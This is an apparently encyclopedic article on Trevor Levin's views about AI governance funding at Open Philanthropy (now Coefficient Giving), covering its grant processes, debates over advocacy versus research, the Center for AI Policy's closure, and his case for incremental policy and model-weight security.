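# Trevor Levin's views on AI governance funding at Open Philanthropy

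## Levin's role and how Open Philanthropy chose AI governance grants

AI governance is the laws, standards, company policies and international agreements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, along with research on them. Non-profit groups do much of the work on catastrophic risk in this field, and they depend heavily on a few philanthropic funders. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Trevor Levin works there on grants for US AI policy, and in forum posts and comments he has given his own views on which policy work deserves money and who should pay for it.

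Levin joined the AI governance and policy team in June 2023, according to *Trevor Levin*, his staff page at Coefficient Giving. He had earlier co-founded the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which runs outreach, courses and research programmes for university students who want to work on the risks of advanced AI, and had spent a summer as a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with one's time and money, he first gave his title as programme associate and later appeared as an associate programme officer. His staff page now lists him as a programme officer.

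Levin's employer, Open Philanthropy, grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Its staff look for and recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them. On 18 November 2025, it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, and linked the change to a plan to advise many more donors. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025. Over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

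Levin's forum profile says that he posts in a personal capacity unless he states otherwise. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the governance team and writes on the forum as lukeprog, has said that Open Philanthropy's AI staff disagree a lot about which grants are good enough to fund, and that they have never decided by majority vote. Levin may therefore praise a project that the funder turned down, or doubt one that it funded. His opinions are those of one grantmaker, though they do tell a reader something about the funder, since he helps to allocate its money and plan its US policy programme.

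### From technical research to policy

In *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, written a year before he took the job, Levin (2022) urged effective altruists ("EAs") at the start of their careers to spend at least a few months trying technical research on how to make AI systems do what people want. He argued that people cannot tell whether they would be very good at something until they try it, so they should begin with whatever would do the most good if they did turn out to be very good at it. He thought this was technical research, partly because he estimated that only 100 to 200 people were doing it full-time, and partly because policy careers would help only if technical researchers eventually solved the problem. He was about 70% confident that more than half of early-career EAs should try it.

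On 27 May 2023 Levin withdrew the conclusion. He now thought that most of these people should try to contribute to AI governance through research, policy work or advocacy, except those with exceptional talent in alignment research or a very strong fit for something else. He had come to see policy as more tractable than before and alignment research as less so. He kept the method (pick the most important thing, and rule it out only for good reasons) but changed the third step. When someone asked how much his reversal should reduce confidence in such advice, he answered that it had not reduced his own much, because following the old advice would still have been a better use of time than almost anything except governance itself, even as preparation for a governance career.

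If policy helps only once technical researchers succeed, then pessimism about technical research should lower the value of policy too, unless policy can do something else, such as buy time or keep dangerous systems from being built. Levin did not discuss this or say what had changed his estimates, though in another comment he listed ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two open letters about AI risk among the causes of the public's new interest in the subject. He started at Open Philanthropy the following month.

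### A team short of grantmakers

Levin joined a small team. Its leader, Muehlhauser, explained why it had stayed small in October 2023, in a public question-and-answer thread about a hiring round for more than 20 posts (Cotra, Hazell and colleagues (2023), in *AMA*). He had led the governance grants since about 2019, but for some years the strategy was so unsettled that he did not want to hire people into roles that might vanish. He called the delay a mistake and said he should have begun to expand by 2021 at the latest. Levin, Alex Lawsen and Julian Hazell joined through hiring rounds he did not advertise, but he wrote that even with them, everyone was overbooked and constantly turning down opportunities for lack of time.

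One anonymous commenter in the thread on Open Philanthropy argued against applying to work there. The commenter said the funder was conservative and inclined to inaction, wanted good relations with the big AI companies, and sometimes used its influence to stop organisations from upsetting the status quo. The commenter thought it might even have done net harm by funding AI companies and encouraging a culture that sent them money and talent. A junior recruit would be unlikely to change any of this, the commenter argued, because many clever people had already tried to change it from within, and someone nearly as good could usually be hired instead.

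Levin, four months into the post and again writing in a personal capacity, disagreed with most of it. He wrote that nobody he worked with on AI felt good about the status quo. His example was the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. He considered the statement disruptive and productive, and Open Philanthropy staff had spent time finding people to sign it. On steering, he said that senior staff engaged with junior colleagues' views and sometimes changed their minds, and that AI was moving so fast that a new hire could shape strategy in areas where nobody had yet worked one out. He added that this was one way in which grantmaker capacity was "a serious bottleneck".

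The example is fair, but it answers only part of the criticism. Levin also wrote that people, including some the funder did not pay, often asked its staff about actions they were planning, and that staff would say so if they thought a plan might be counterproductive. He was describing advice, but an organisation hoping for a grant from the largest funder in its field can experience the same conversation as pressure. Levin and the critic may have had the same conversations in mind.

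Levin had better grounds for his claims about new staff, a subject on which the critic was relying on impressions. A second recent recruit said that Muehlhauser had repeatedly invited disagreement and acted on it. In a later comment, Muehlhauser (posting as lukeprog) named Levin among four people hired early in their careers who had all directed large sums and contributed to the team's strategy within 18 months. Muehlhauser was praising his own hires, but his account was specific.

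Muehlhauser and Eli Rose, who worked on another of the funder's teams, both said in the thread that if the top few applicants in past rounds had disappeared, they would probably have hired nobody or far fewer people. This supports Levin's view that good candidates are hard to replace. It also means the funder partly created the shortage through its hiring bar, which Rose tentatively guessed had been somewhat too high.

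### The 2024 request for proposals

In July 2024 this stretched team invited applications from anyone, in any country. Hazell (2024), in *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP*, posted the news on 17 July. The announcement is Hazell's and the full text is the funder's, so both are evidence of what the team wanted to fund and neither gives Levin's own words. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* named six subject areas:

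- Technical AI governance, meaning technical work that makes rules workable or informs them. Examples were tests of what a model can do, security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and compute governance, which acts on AI through the chips it needs.
- Policy development: working out government proposals in enough detail for policymakers to debate them and put them into practice.
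- Frontier company policy, or practices that the leading developers could adopt by choice or under a legal duty. These included incident reporting, outside audits and "if-then commitments", in which a company promises a particular precaution if a model shows a particular dangerous ability.
- International governance: paths to broad multilateral arrangements, and better cooperation among the main states.
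- Law, from liability and antitrust questions to the sound drafting of AI legislation.
- Strategic analysis and threat modelling, which covers how AI might cause a catastrophe, when very powerful systems might arrive, and how fast they might improve from there.

Five of the six descriptions begin with "developing and vetting", and none mentions lobbying or public campaigns. The funder did have some interest in advocacy, however. Its 2023 hiring round had included a senior post for US AI policy advocacy, and the request allowed exceptional proposals outside the six areas. Levin set out his tests for good advocacy in forum comments, not in this document.

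Open Philanthropy excluded work that was not likely to have major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI, and work that better suited another of its open requests on AI. The first exclusion was broader. Even an excellent project on AI and hiring discrimination, for example, would have been ineligible unless it also bore on catastrophic risks.

Applicants could propose research, training or mentorship, general support for an existing organisation, or some other project. For research, Open Philanthropy preferred people with a track record who worked at or with an established institution, and it suggested they consider whether any of the most plausible findings would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. Its examples of training included the Horizon Institute for Public Service fellowship. Examples of other projects included a conference, a database of AI incidents and a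 website that tracks companies' safety promises. Open Philanthropy discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims, but would consider a new organisation built around one well-defined project.

Open Philanthropy set a higher standard for general support, which a group can spend as it likes, and expected the group's plans to resemble work it had already done well. It could give general support to 501(c)(3) organisations, their foreign equivalents, and 501(c)(4) organisations. Under US tax law, 501(c)(3)s are ordinary charities that may lobby only within limits, while 501(c)(4)s may lobby freely but donors cannot deduct gifts to them as they can with 501(c)(3)s.

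Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, a short form that Open Philanthropy asked them to spend no more than an hour on. It aimed to respond within three weeks, usually within one, and usually gave no feedback. Applicants who were invited to continue wrote a full proposal, which Open Philanthropy expected to take two to six hours, and waited up to three more weeks for a response. If the proposal passed this stage, a staff member opened an investigation and worked out the details and budget with the applicant.

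Staff judged the first form mainly on whether the project had a plausible route to reducing catastrophic risk, and whether the applicant had done similar work well and showed good strategic judgement. At the later stage, they also considered the project's risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. The funder wanted applicants to identify the few risks that mattered rather than list every one. A first grant would typically be $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and could be renewed, possibly at a larger size, once there was evidence of success. Applicants with smaller projects were expected to try other funders first.

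Money was short as well as time. More than 20 other philanthropists had asked to hear about good opportunities, and Open Philanthropy thought their giving in the field would probably exceed $50 million in 2024. But these donors did not act on most of its recommendations, and Open Philanthropy warned that some proposals it liked would go unfunded. It guessed that philanthropy aimed at catastrophic AI risk totaled less than $200 million a year, compared with roughly $10 billion for climate change in 2022, though it said the two figures may not be comparable.

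### From open applications to filling gaps

The hour-long form was meant to save time for applicants and staff, but by making it easy to apply, it may also have helped bring in more applications than the team could handle. On 16 October 2024, three months after the request opened, Open Philanthropy reported that the number of applications had overwhelmed its staff. It kept the request open and continued to read every application, but it raised the bar and said it would now reject some proposals it would earlier have taken forward. A rejection after that date is therefore weak evidence that the team thought an idea was bad.

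More hiring did not remove the constraint, which by late 2025 included a shortage of leadership capacity. Rosenfeld and maura (2025), in *Open Phil’s GCR team is growing*, called this an increasingly important bottleneck for the funder's work on global catastrophic risks (GCR) and advertised for several chiefs of staff to relieve it. lukeprog has since listed reasons why a group the funder rates highly can still be short of money. Two of them concern staff time. Staff may be too busy to consider a renewal soon, or may be unable to keep checking whether each recent grantee could now use more.

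The request closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* says the funder wanted its staff to spend less time on the scheme and more on finding and addressing gaps that may be critical to handling transformative AI. It still expected its AI governance giving to grow in 2026, and thought it likely that it would invite proposals again, without saying when. Muehlhauser calls the new emphasis "active grantmaking". Staff identify something missing, outline a project that would supply it and recruit a founder to run it, which he says usually takes far more time and context than answering applications. The change therefore does little to relieve the shortage of staff time that Levin described in 2023, and it leaves groups with ideas the staff have not thought of one less way to seek funding. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a September 2026 call for founders to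 launch ambitious AI safety initiatives, partly restored that option for people willing to start something large.

According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. These categories may leave out much of the policy work. Adding the $65 million for biosecurity brings the 2025 total to $416 million, whereas Rosenfeld and maura had expected well over $500 million for AI and biosecurity that year. Governance grants could explain part of the difference, but the higher figure was a forecast, and neither source gives a separate total for AI governance.

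## Which advocacy and training Levin thinks worth funding

Levin set out most of his views on advocacy, meaning work to persuade policymakers or the public, while answering a critic. On 8 December 2023, EU policymakers announced a deal on the AI Act, a wide-ranging law. A week later, in *EU policymakers reach an agreement on the AI Act*, Levin (2023) explained what the Act might mean for catastrophic risk and how readers could help make it effective. His job at the time included EU policy, though he told readers he was not an expert on it.

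One reader replied on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, that Levin had left out politics. The critic thought many readers might do more good through advocacy than through research. The critic also suspected that Open Philanthropy's wariness of campaigns and lobbying had influenced both the available funding and the field's culture, and so had helped cause people to put too much into research and too little into persuasion. The critic admitted having no compelling evidence for this and did not blame Levin, who was new to the job, but asked him to spend at least five minutes looking for blind spots in the culture around him.

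Levin also posted his reply on the Effective Altruism Forum on 20 December. He agreed that ambitious advocacy got too little serious thought. But he thought it far from clear that people should have moved effort from policy research or work on the ground in Brussels into public communications. He called Open Philanthropy's strategy "pretty bullish" on advocacy, and said the team had needed time to find staff who could learn the area and begin making grants.

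The staffing explanation is only partly convincing. Judging research takes staff time too, so a shortage of staff does not by itself shift grants from advocacy to research. It would if the team already knew research and had to learn advocacy from scratch, which is roughly what Levin described. But the funder's request for proposals seven months later still left out lobbying and campaigns, and in 2026 its staff were still short of time, as they wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

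The critic pressed Levin to say which advocacy he had funded, which he had turned down or thought harmful, and what he thought of the best-known groups. Outsiders could see that Open Philanthropy was not funding some of the main advocacy efforts, but they did not know why. Levin conceded that Open Philanthropy had published less of its thinking than would be ideal. He said an "increasingly adversarial environment" limited how open it could be without undermining its partners' work.

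Levin then gave his own opinions, stressing that they were personal. He liked more advocacy efforts than he thought Open Philanthropy should fund, because grants had to meet a higher standard and because Open Philanthropy was sometimes the wrong funder for a project. Muehlhauser has since written in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures, for example, did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy, and that his team recommended such projects to other donors.

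The distinction is reasonable, but it means groups can't infer from Levin's praise that they are close to getting a grant, or from the lack of a grant that he thinks badly of them. He also didn't name any projects the funder had turned down, though the critic had asked for examples.

### His verdicts on particular groups

Levin said Open Philanthropy had funded AI policy advocacy by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and the policy writer Sam Hammond. He said both had strong records of explaining policy ideas to the audiences that mattered and understood the technical and governance problems that policy had to solve. He did not know in detail how their work was going, so his comments describe what Open Philanthropy hoped to get from the funding.

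Levin was also excited about the European work of the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, which operated very differently. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter caused some controversy, but Levin thought it had started a public conversation and given policymakers context, which made their talks with The Future Society, a quieter policy group, more productive. He knew less about either group's work in the United States, but he respected their outreach to policymakers there and thought it did more good than harm.

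Levin thought the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), then six months old, was doing good work so far in lobbying the US Congress for strict safety legislation. He valued its thinking about which policies would be effective and said its staff seemed to be learning quickly, though they had less of a track record.

Levin's main disagreement was with ControlAI, a campaign group run by Andrea Miotti. ControlAI had attacked responsible scaling policies, in which an AI company promises to add safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Levin agreed that these policies were insufficient, but he objected to calling them counterproductive "safety-washing", because a company that expects to be attacked for publishing a policy has less reason to write one. The "safety-washing" charge could still be fair if voluntary promises led governments to delay binding rules, and Levin did not address that possibility.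 He thought Miotti's proposal for an international body called MAGIC deserved further work.

Levin was unsure about PauseAI and the activist Holly Elmore. He approved of a protest at which activists handed Meta employees copies of a research paper about open-source AI, since it might start useful thinking inside the company. He also thought it very good to make more people aware that AI could be catastrophic. Calling specifically for a pause seemed more complicated to him, because some policies called a pause are better than others. The public seemed fairly receptive, but the demand might put off the experts policymakers defer to. It might also prompt useful discussion of narrower rules. He worried that activists in this camp sometimes overstated or simplified their claims.

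### Four tests for advocacy

More generally, Levin put most weight on doing advocacy well, which for him meant choosing a kind that suits one's abilities. Someone with long experience in Congress should meet congressional staff, a gifted writer might start a blog, and a veteran of animal welfare campaigns could apply the same techniques to AI. He contrasted this with finding the most important kind of advocacy and then doing it as well as one can, although the second approach is close to the method he had recommended for choosing a career.

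The two pieces of advice fit together if failure does more harm in advocacy. Someone who tries technical research and does badly has mostly wasted their own time, whereas a clumsy lobbyist can make an office less willing to meet the next one. Levin said that comparative advantage mattered most where the risk of backfiring was high. His test would rule out a researcher who decides that Congress matters most and starts booking meetings without knowing how it works. CAIP began in much that way, with four volunteers who had no political experience, but Levin still praised it. He seems to have given it some credit for learning fast.

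He also wanted advocates to avoid misleading implications, not just false statements, and to make clear how confident they were and how strong the evidence was. An advocate could meet this standard while warning of human extinction, provided the uncertainty was plain, but not while describing a model's behaviour in a contrived experiment as if ordinary users should expect it. Levin was "very, very nervous" about winning in the short term with bad arguments. He noted that Congress had already grown concerned that arguments about AI safety lacked rigour, though he disputed most of its examples.

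Levin thinks some of the most useful advocacy looks much like research. If only specialists in AI alignment can follow an idea, he thinks someone should write it up clearly and rigorously enough for academics, policymakers and the public to criticise or adopt it. This favours careful public explanations over slogans and over papers that only specialists will read. Such writing could count as either research or advocacy, which complicates the critic's complaint.

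Finally, other things being equal, advocates should try not to make enemies. Levin wanted AI safety to remain somewhat bipartisan and to avoid further alienating mainstream machine-learning researchers and people who work on fairness and bias in AI. He hoped people from those communities would be the ones to improve relations. This test counts against party branding and sneering at concerns about bias. It still allows some conflict, since Levin had just praised a letter that caused some and accepted that avoiding conflict sometimes has serious drawbacks.

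Being bipartisan also requires people who can speak to each party. Muehlhauser wrote that his team had looked for right-of-centre projects for years and was short of promising opportunities, not money. If he is right, Good Ventures' limits matter less than they seem to, as long as other donors act on the team's recommendations.

### Judging the Horizon fellowship

Levin applies a different standard to training. He has recommended the Horizon Institute for Public Service to donors. Its fellowship places people with technical knowledge in US government offices and think tanks. In a forum comment, tlevin answered doubts about its effectiveness. Judging from his reply, the doubters had looked at what fellows published and suspected supporters of taking their quality for granted.

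Levin argued that public output is a poor measure of almost any talent programme. He would instead look at where participants work soon after the programme ends and make a subjective judgement of how good they are. He considered Horizon "objectively strong" on job placements. He had also spent some time assessing its fellows and thought them good on average, but he could share little of the evidence and acknowledged that this was not an especially satisfying answer.

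He is right about publications, since a congressional aide may spend a year improving a bill and have nothing public to show for it. But he did not mention that a fellowship that picks excellent people will report excellent placements even if those people would have found similar jobs without it. To measure what Horizon adds, one would need to compare its fellows with similar applicants who narrowly missed a place. Even then, a donor could not tell from a fellow's job in the right office whether the fellow uses it well, so much of the case depends on the private judgement that outsiders cannot check.

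Horizon does not specifically train advocates, and few programmes do. Tristan Williams, who worked at CAIP, writes in *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* (2025) that funders want experienced advocates they already trust, but newcomers have few junior jobs in which to gain experience or trust. Most advocates have worked for ten years or more. Williams wants a new organisation to train and place beginners, and wrote that Open Philanthropy appeared open to applications to start one. One of his reviewers warned that choosing trainees would be hard, because giving the wrong person a platform could hurt funders and the wider movement. Levin's similar worry about advocacy backfiring makes the quality of participants matter even more in advocacy training than in research training.

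### What became of the Center for AI Policy

CAIP grew from four volunteers to a team of ten by January 2025, including former congressional staff. Its main proposal was a model bill that would require outside audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a government office block their release. Its staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three offices accepted CAIP's suggested changes to their draft bills, but none of those bills passed.

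In 2024, several donors wrote the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) six-figure cheques after a half-hour call, but in 2025 the money stopped. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, announced in May that CAIP had about $150,000 left and needed $133,000 a month. Open Philanthropy and several other funders had declined to fund it. By Green-Lowe's account, none offered a specific criticism of its work. Some said they had better options or no longer thought politics was an effective route, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was not a good use of money. CAIP stopped most of its work in June 2025 and laid off most of its staff. It kept a small reserve for confidential reviews of federal bills and a grassroots network, and estimated that restarting would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months.

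In a series of seven posts, Green-Lowe blamed the funders' preference for research. He estimated that US AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate, and argued that the field already had more good policy ideas than it could present to anyone with power. To explain why funders kept paying for more research, he counted the AI safety grant staff at five of them. He gave full weight to people with several years in political advocacy, half weight to borderline cases and 15% to people with about a year's experience. This came to the equivalent of five advocacy experts and 19 researchers, or nearly one to four. He concluded that funders should hire more political professionals, because people tend to favour work they understand.

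The two ratios are similar, but that does not show which caused the other. Funders who had concluded on the merits that research mattered more would also have hired researchers. Green-Lowe chose the weights himself, shortly after most of the funders he was counting had refused him money. Still, he had shown them a draft, and several corrected factual errors. He wrote that none gave a satisfying answer to his main charge. He acknowledged that Open Philanthropy had hired a governance expert in April 2025, just after it decided not to fund CAIP.

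Williams gives a more mixed explanation, which is more persuasive because he is a former employee who wants more money for advocacy. While he was writing, several people who knew the funders told him that the problem was mainly CAIP itself. It had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable roles and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. Other advocacy groups had started without visible money problems, and Open Philanthropy had made large grants to one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, including for its lobbying arm.

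Williams still thought funders had set the bar too high. They feared that weak groups would use up policymakers' time or turn AI into a partisan issue. He replied that a good meeting makes a policymaker's office more interested in the subject, and that AI may become partisan whether or not safety advocates take part. He was 90% confident that direct advocacy received between 1% and 15% of all AI safety funding. A best guess of 2.5% would be about $20 million a year, but the range is wide because many grants are never publicly listed.

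This is compatible with Levin's praise of CAIP in 2023, since he had said he liked more groups than the funder should support, and he may have changed his mind by 2025. But the episode shows a drawback of the discretion he had defended. If CAIP's hiring was the problem, its director needed to know while he could still fix it, and he says the funders told him nothing that specific.

### The 2026 argument about political will

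A year after CAIP closed, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026), in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, argued for advocacy again, on broader grounds. Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does advocacy, and tells readers to discount his view for that reason. He argues that AI companies and governments are neglecting safety measures that researchers worked out long ago, so more ideas will help less than persuading the 100 to 1,000 people with the most influence over policy. He believes most of them have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He would move US AI governance from 3.6 researchers per advocate, a figure he takes from Green-Lowe, to equal numbers or even three advocates per researcher.

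Levin supports his view with a survey of AI safety leaders from the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security, in which respondents put advocacy, policy and governance at the top of their priorities. The survey supports his view less than it appears to, because policy and governance work includes a great deal of research, so people on either side of the dispute could have given that answer.

Segerie also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. He found the word "takeover" in one and "superintelligence" in 15, while 518 mentioned "cyber". A reader used an AI model to check the meaning of each submission and found that 108 (7%) raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie accepted that his search terms had been too narrow, but counted only about ten submissions that mentioned extinction or human disempowerment. The corrected figures still support his claim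 that few organisations raise the worst risks in such settings.

Levin thinks some groups are choosing not to name the risks that worry them. About ten groups, most of which had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI, sent a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risk, for fear that officials would dismiss it. CeSIA declined to sign. Levin's rule about misleading implications is also relevant, because officials who read the submission could reasonably conclude that its signatories are not worried about catastrophe.

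Segerie responds to the danger of backfiring by saying that AI policy is already partisan. By his own figures, that does not seem true, at least in Congress, where 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats had publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI by mid-2026. Levin's bipartisan test can therefore still help keep the issue from becoming partisan there.

Segerie and Levin agree that a field needs both insiders and outsiders, as Levin implied when he praised the two groups in Brussels. They differ more over who should do the work. Segerie says it takes less skill than people assume, and he wants funders to stop treating repetition as waste, since policymakers rarely change their minds until several independent people have told them the same thing. As an example of what one person can do, he cites ControlAI's only campaigner in Canada, who persuaded members of parliament from several parties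 to sign a statement and prompted hearings on superintelligence. This success is evidence that a blunt campaign group can get legislators to listen, though it does not refute Levin's 2023 complaint about ControlAI, which concerned the group's attack on company policies.

A professional policy advocate who largely agreed with Segerie warned that repeating the wrong message can do harm. The advocate cited a randomised trial by Social Change Lab, with about 3,500 participants, that tested how people responded to 11 possible harms from AI. Extinction resonated least, and reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. Job losses, which people tend to mention first, were among the weakest at getting them to act. If those results also hold for policymakers, more advocates will help only if they know what to say, and finding that out takes research.

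## Levin's policy aims and his case for small steps

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT, and most of it governs particular uses of AI. Levin later described how his opinion of it changed during 2023. In the second quarter he realised that it might also cover the future systems that worried him most, and he hoped it would pass. By the third quarter he had learned that, depending on how officials and standards bodies interpreted its wording, the Act could require useful precautions or merely add costs at many points while missing the most important ones. In November France and Germany tried to remove the rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and he feared the Act would achieve little. In December negotiators found a way to concentrate the costs on the most dangerous models, and he became hopeful again.

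The deal settled most of the text but left many details to standards organisations and national authorities. Levin therefore urged readers who wanted to reduce catastrophic risk to consider working at standards bodies and in the relevant EU offices. He thought the Act could still fail if the rules stayed too vague, industry captured the process, lawsuits slowed it down, or the burden grew so heavy that AI companies left the European market and ignored the law.

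Levin does not treat such risks as a reason to avoid regulation. When a forum user argued that advocating AI regulation does more harm than good, Levin answered that the user had shown only that governments will probably regulate AI badly by default. He said the user also needed to show that AI rules would turn out like the US law on environmental reviews, which he counts as a failure, rather than like the Clean Air Act or the bans on leaded petrol. He added that other people would push for harmful rules whether or not safety advocates took part.

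### The Overton window and the ratchet

The Overton window is the range of policies that people take seriously at a given time. Some advocates demand a policy well outside it, hoping that milder versions will then look reasonable. In April 2024 Levin argued that people working on AI safety policy relied too much on this idea. He wanted them to think more about the ratchet effect, in which small gains are hard to reverse and each makes the next easier.

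Levin had the impression that the more effective people in Washington look for small wins that are good in themselves and leave less to ask for later. He also worried that one group's radical demand could make its allies look unreasonable too, because busy policymakers judge proposals quickly, by signs of credibility and consensus. The Overton window, the range of policies seen as acceptable, can in principle narrow as well as widen, but Levin thought the image of a window made people forget this.

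Levin said he knew of little systematic evidence either way, and asked for some. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed to research on anchoring, in which an extreme opening figure pulls the final one towards it, and on the "radical flank effect", in which radical activism raises public support for moderate demands. The reader said some studies of the radical flank effect found the opposite, but that the evidence on balance supported it. Levin called the reply "pretty compelling". The best research anyone offered him counted against his view, though much of it concerned shoppers and the general public, who may not react as legislators do.

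A commenter with long experience in Washington disputed Levin's account of how Congress works. The commenter wrote that Congress now passes fewer bills than at any time in the modern period, and that those it does pass tend to be very large. Some are transformative laws such as Obamacare. Others are packages that Congress has to pass, such as the renewal of the aviation agency's powers, to which members attach many small proposals. The commenter could not think of anyone influential who pursued small wins. But a small proposal can become law as part of a must-pass package, so the commenter's argument is stronger against small bills than against small requests.

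Akash, another commenter, had asked roughly 20 to 40 policymakers outside the AI safety community what annoyed them in meetings. None complained about radical ideas. The closest complaint was about visitors who did not understand why their idea could not happen quickly, for example because a committee had to approve it. Akash concluded that advocates lose goodwill by being uninformed, rude or vague about what they want. The sample is small, and an official who thinks a visitor is a crank may not say so to the next visitor with similar views. Still, Akash gave more evidence than Levin offered for his impression.

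Levin replied that the two explanations overlap, because a radical proposal is harder to explain well and usually needs a more complicated procedure. Amending an existing export-control law is simpler than creating an agency to license the training of AI models, an idea he placed outside Washington's Overton window. His example of a successful user of the ratchet was the farm lobby, which makes friends with everyone and collects subsidies worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

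He also distinguished warnings from demands. He thought the public warnings by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had been great. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME* called for a worldwide halt to advanced AI training, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres. Levin regularly heard people cite "bombing datacenters" as an extreme idea. Sometimes this seemed to make milder proposals look sensible, but often people used it as proof that safety advocates were clumsy or wanted crazy things.

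Levin conceded that if very powerful AI is only about three years away, there is no time to build on small wins, and it would be better to take a 2% chance on the policy one thinks would actually work. With five years, he still preferred small steps, with modest wins in 2024 and 2026 putting advocates in a better position to get the full policy by 2029. By December 2026, about three years of that schedule remained. His concession therefore now applies to anyone who still expects 2029 to be decisive, unless the early wins have already given advocates something to build on.

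### Transparency and security

Levin has also described what the steps should lead to. In another post, he wrote that he sometimes thinks policy on catastrophic AI risk comes down to requiring transparency and security for models that could dramatically speed up research and development. He had in mind a model that could improve later training runs enough to lead to systems far beyond human level within about 12 months.

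Transparency would mean that the public and scientists know such a model exists and can read at least an edited version of its safety case, the developer's structured argument that the model is safe enough. Outside researchers would also have some access to test it for dangerous behaviour. Security would mean that nobody can steal the model, so that several rivals do not rush through the same dangerous stage at once. Levin invited proposals on either subject, both of which fitted the team's request for proposals, and said he and his colleagues might fund them.

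The two aims can conflict. Levin acknowledged that a company with a nearly autonomous AI researcher and poor security has good reason not to announce it, and he called the best balance between the aims an important subject for research. One commenter preferred to station government inspectors in the laboratories and keep the details classified, since publicity might attract thieves. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* favors openness instead. Under its proposal for "Total Research Transparency", algorithms would probably leak to covert projects, and the main safeguard would be to stop anyone from developing new secret algorithms. Levin most fears a leak of trained models' weights, which a developer could still guard while publishing its methods.

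In a later comment, tlevin suggested a possible bargain over the reach of regulation with the investor Peter Thiel, who fears both AI catastrophe and an overbearing state. Government would leave alone AI whose effects resembled those of the 1990s internet, adding perhaps 10% to GDP in total, and would aggressively regulate any AI that could kill billions of people. Tests before release would determine which kind a model was. Models available when he wrote would have faced very light rules at most.

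This bargain depends on a wide gap between useful AI and catastrophic AI. Levin conceded that a model might become dangerous in biology before AI had added 10% to GDP, but he would be surprised, because making a weapon involves physical work that he expected would be hard for AI for some time. If he is wrong, the strict rules would apply to ordinary commercial products, and people who distrust regulation would have much less reason to accept the bargain.

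### The stolen-weights example

To explain why security matters so much, Levin imagined a leader and a rival, which could be companies or countries. The leader has a model that can automate 90% of AI research. At full speed, the leader needs 4 months to train a much better model, and 4 more to train one that is basically superintelligent. The rival has a fifth of the computing power, so each step takes it 20 months. It can start at once if it has the leader's model weights. Otherwise, it first needs about 18 months to build a comparable model.

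The leader wins easily on those central figures even after a theft, taking 8 months to the rival's 40. But neither side knows the figures. The leader thinks the rival might need from 5 to 80 months, and the rival thinks the leader might need 1 to 16. Neither can check whether the other is keeping a promise to spend half its computing power on safety. A cautious leader therefore plans for the shortest time the rival might plausibly need.

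| | Rival has the weights | Rival lacks the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's time to match the leader's current model | 0 months | 18 months (range 12–24) |
| Rival's time from there to superintelligence | 20 + 20 months | 20 + 20 months |
| Shortest time the leader plans for | 5 months | 12 + 5 = 17 months |
| Leader's own time at full speed | 4 + 4 months | 4 + 4 months |

With 17 months, the leader has time to slow down. If it uses half its computing power for safety, its 8 months of work take 16, which is still within the 17. It also has more time to negotiate with the rival and find ways to verify promises. With 5 months, it might lose even at full speed. Levin expected transparency to help here too, because a public that knew what was happening would put enormous pressure on the leader to use its time well.

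His arithmetic is mistaken, because five months is the low estimate for only one of the two steps the rival has to complete. Doubling it gives the leader about 10 months if there is a theft and 22 if there isn't. The theft still takes 12 months from the leader, but the choice is less desperate. With 10 months, the leader could finish first while using a fifth of its computing power for safety, and with 22 it could use nearly two-thirds.

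Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, was not sure that better security would make a race less intense. Two evenly matched rivals might each see a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If both dread that possibility, each invests more, notices the other doing the same, and invests more again. They might stop if they could see each other's models, as nuclear powers can count each other's warheads. Habryka also thought that companies would race less hard if they expected competitors to copy their work almost immediately.

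Levin answered that counting a rival's warheads does not give anyone more warheads, whereas copying its AI model produces a working model that can speed up development of the next. He added that a country with several thousand warheads gains almost nothing from more, while one that pauses AI development may give its rival a huge advantage. Habryka agreed that the spread of such models was an important concern but remained unsure of the overall effect on a race.

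Levin has the stronger argument here, since Habryka's remedy for uncertainty gives the rival the means to race. Habryka's practical doubt is harder to answer. He thought protecting weights from a determined state would be an unprecedented achievement in computer security. Another commenter replied that timing matters most. If a state steals a model just before its developer becomes secure, the developer has to race against a much stronger competitor, so earlier protection helps even if it doesn't last.

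### How the small steps have fared

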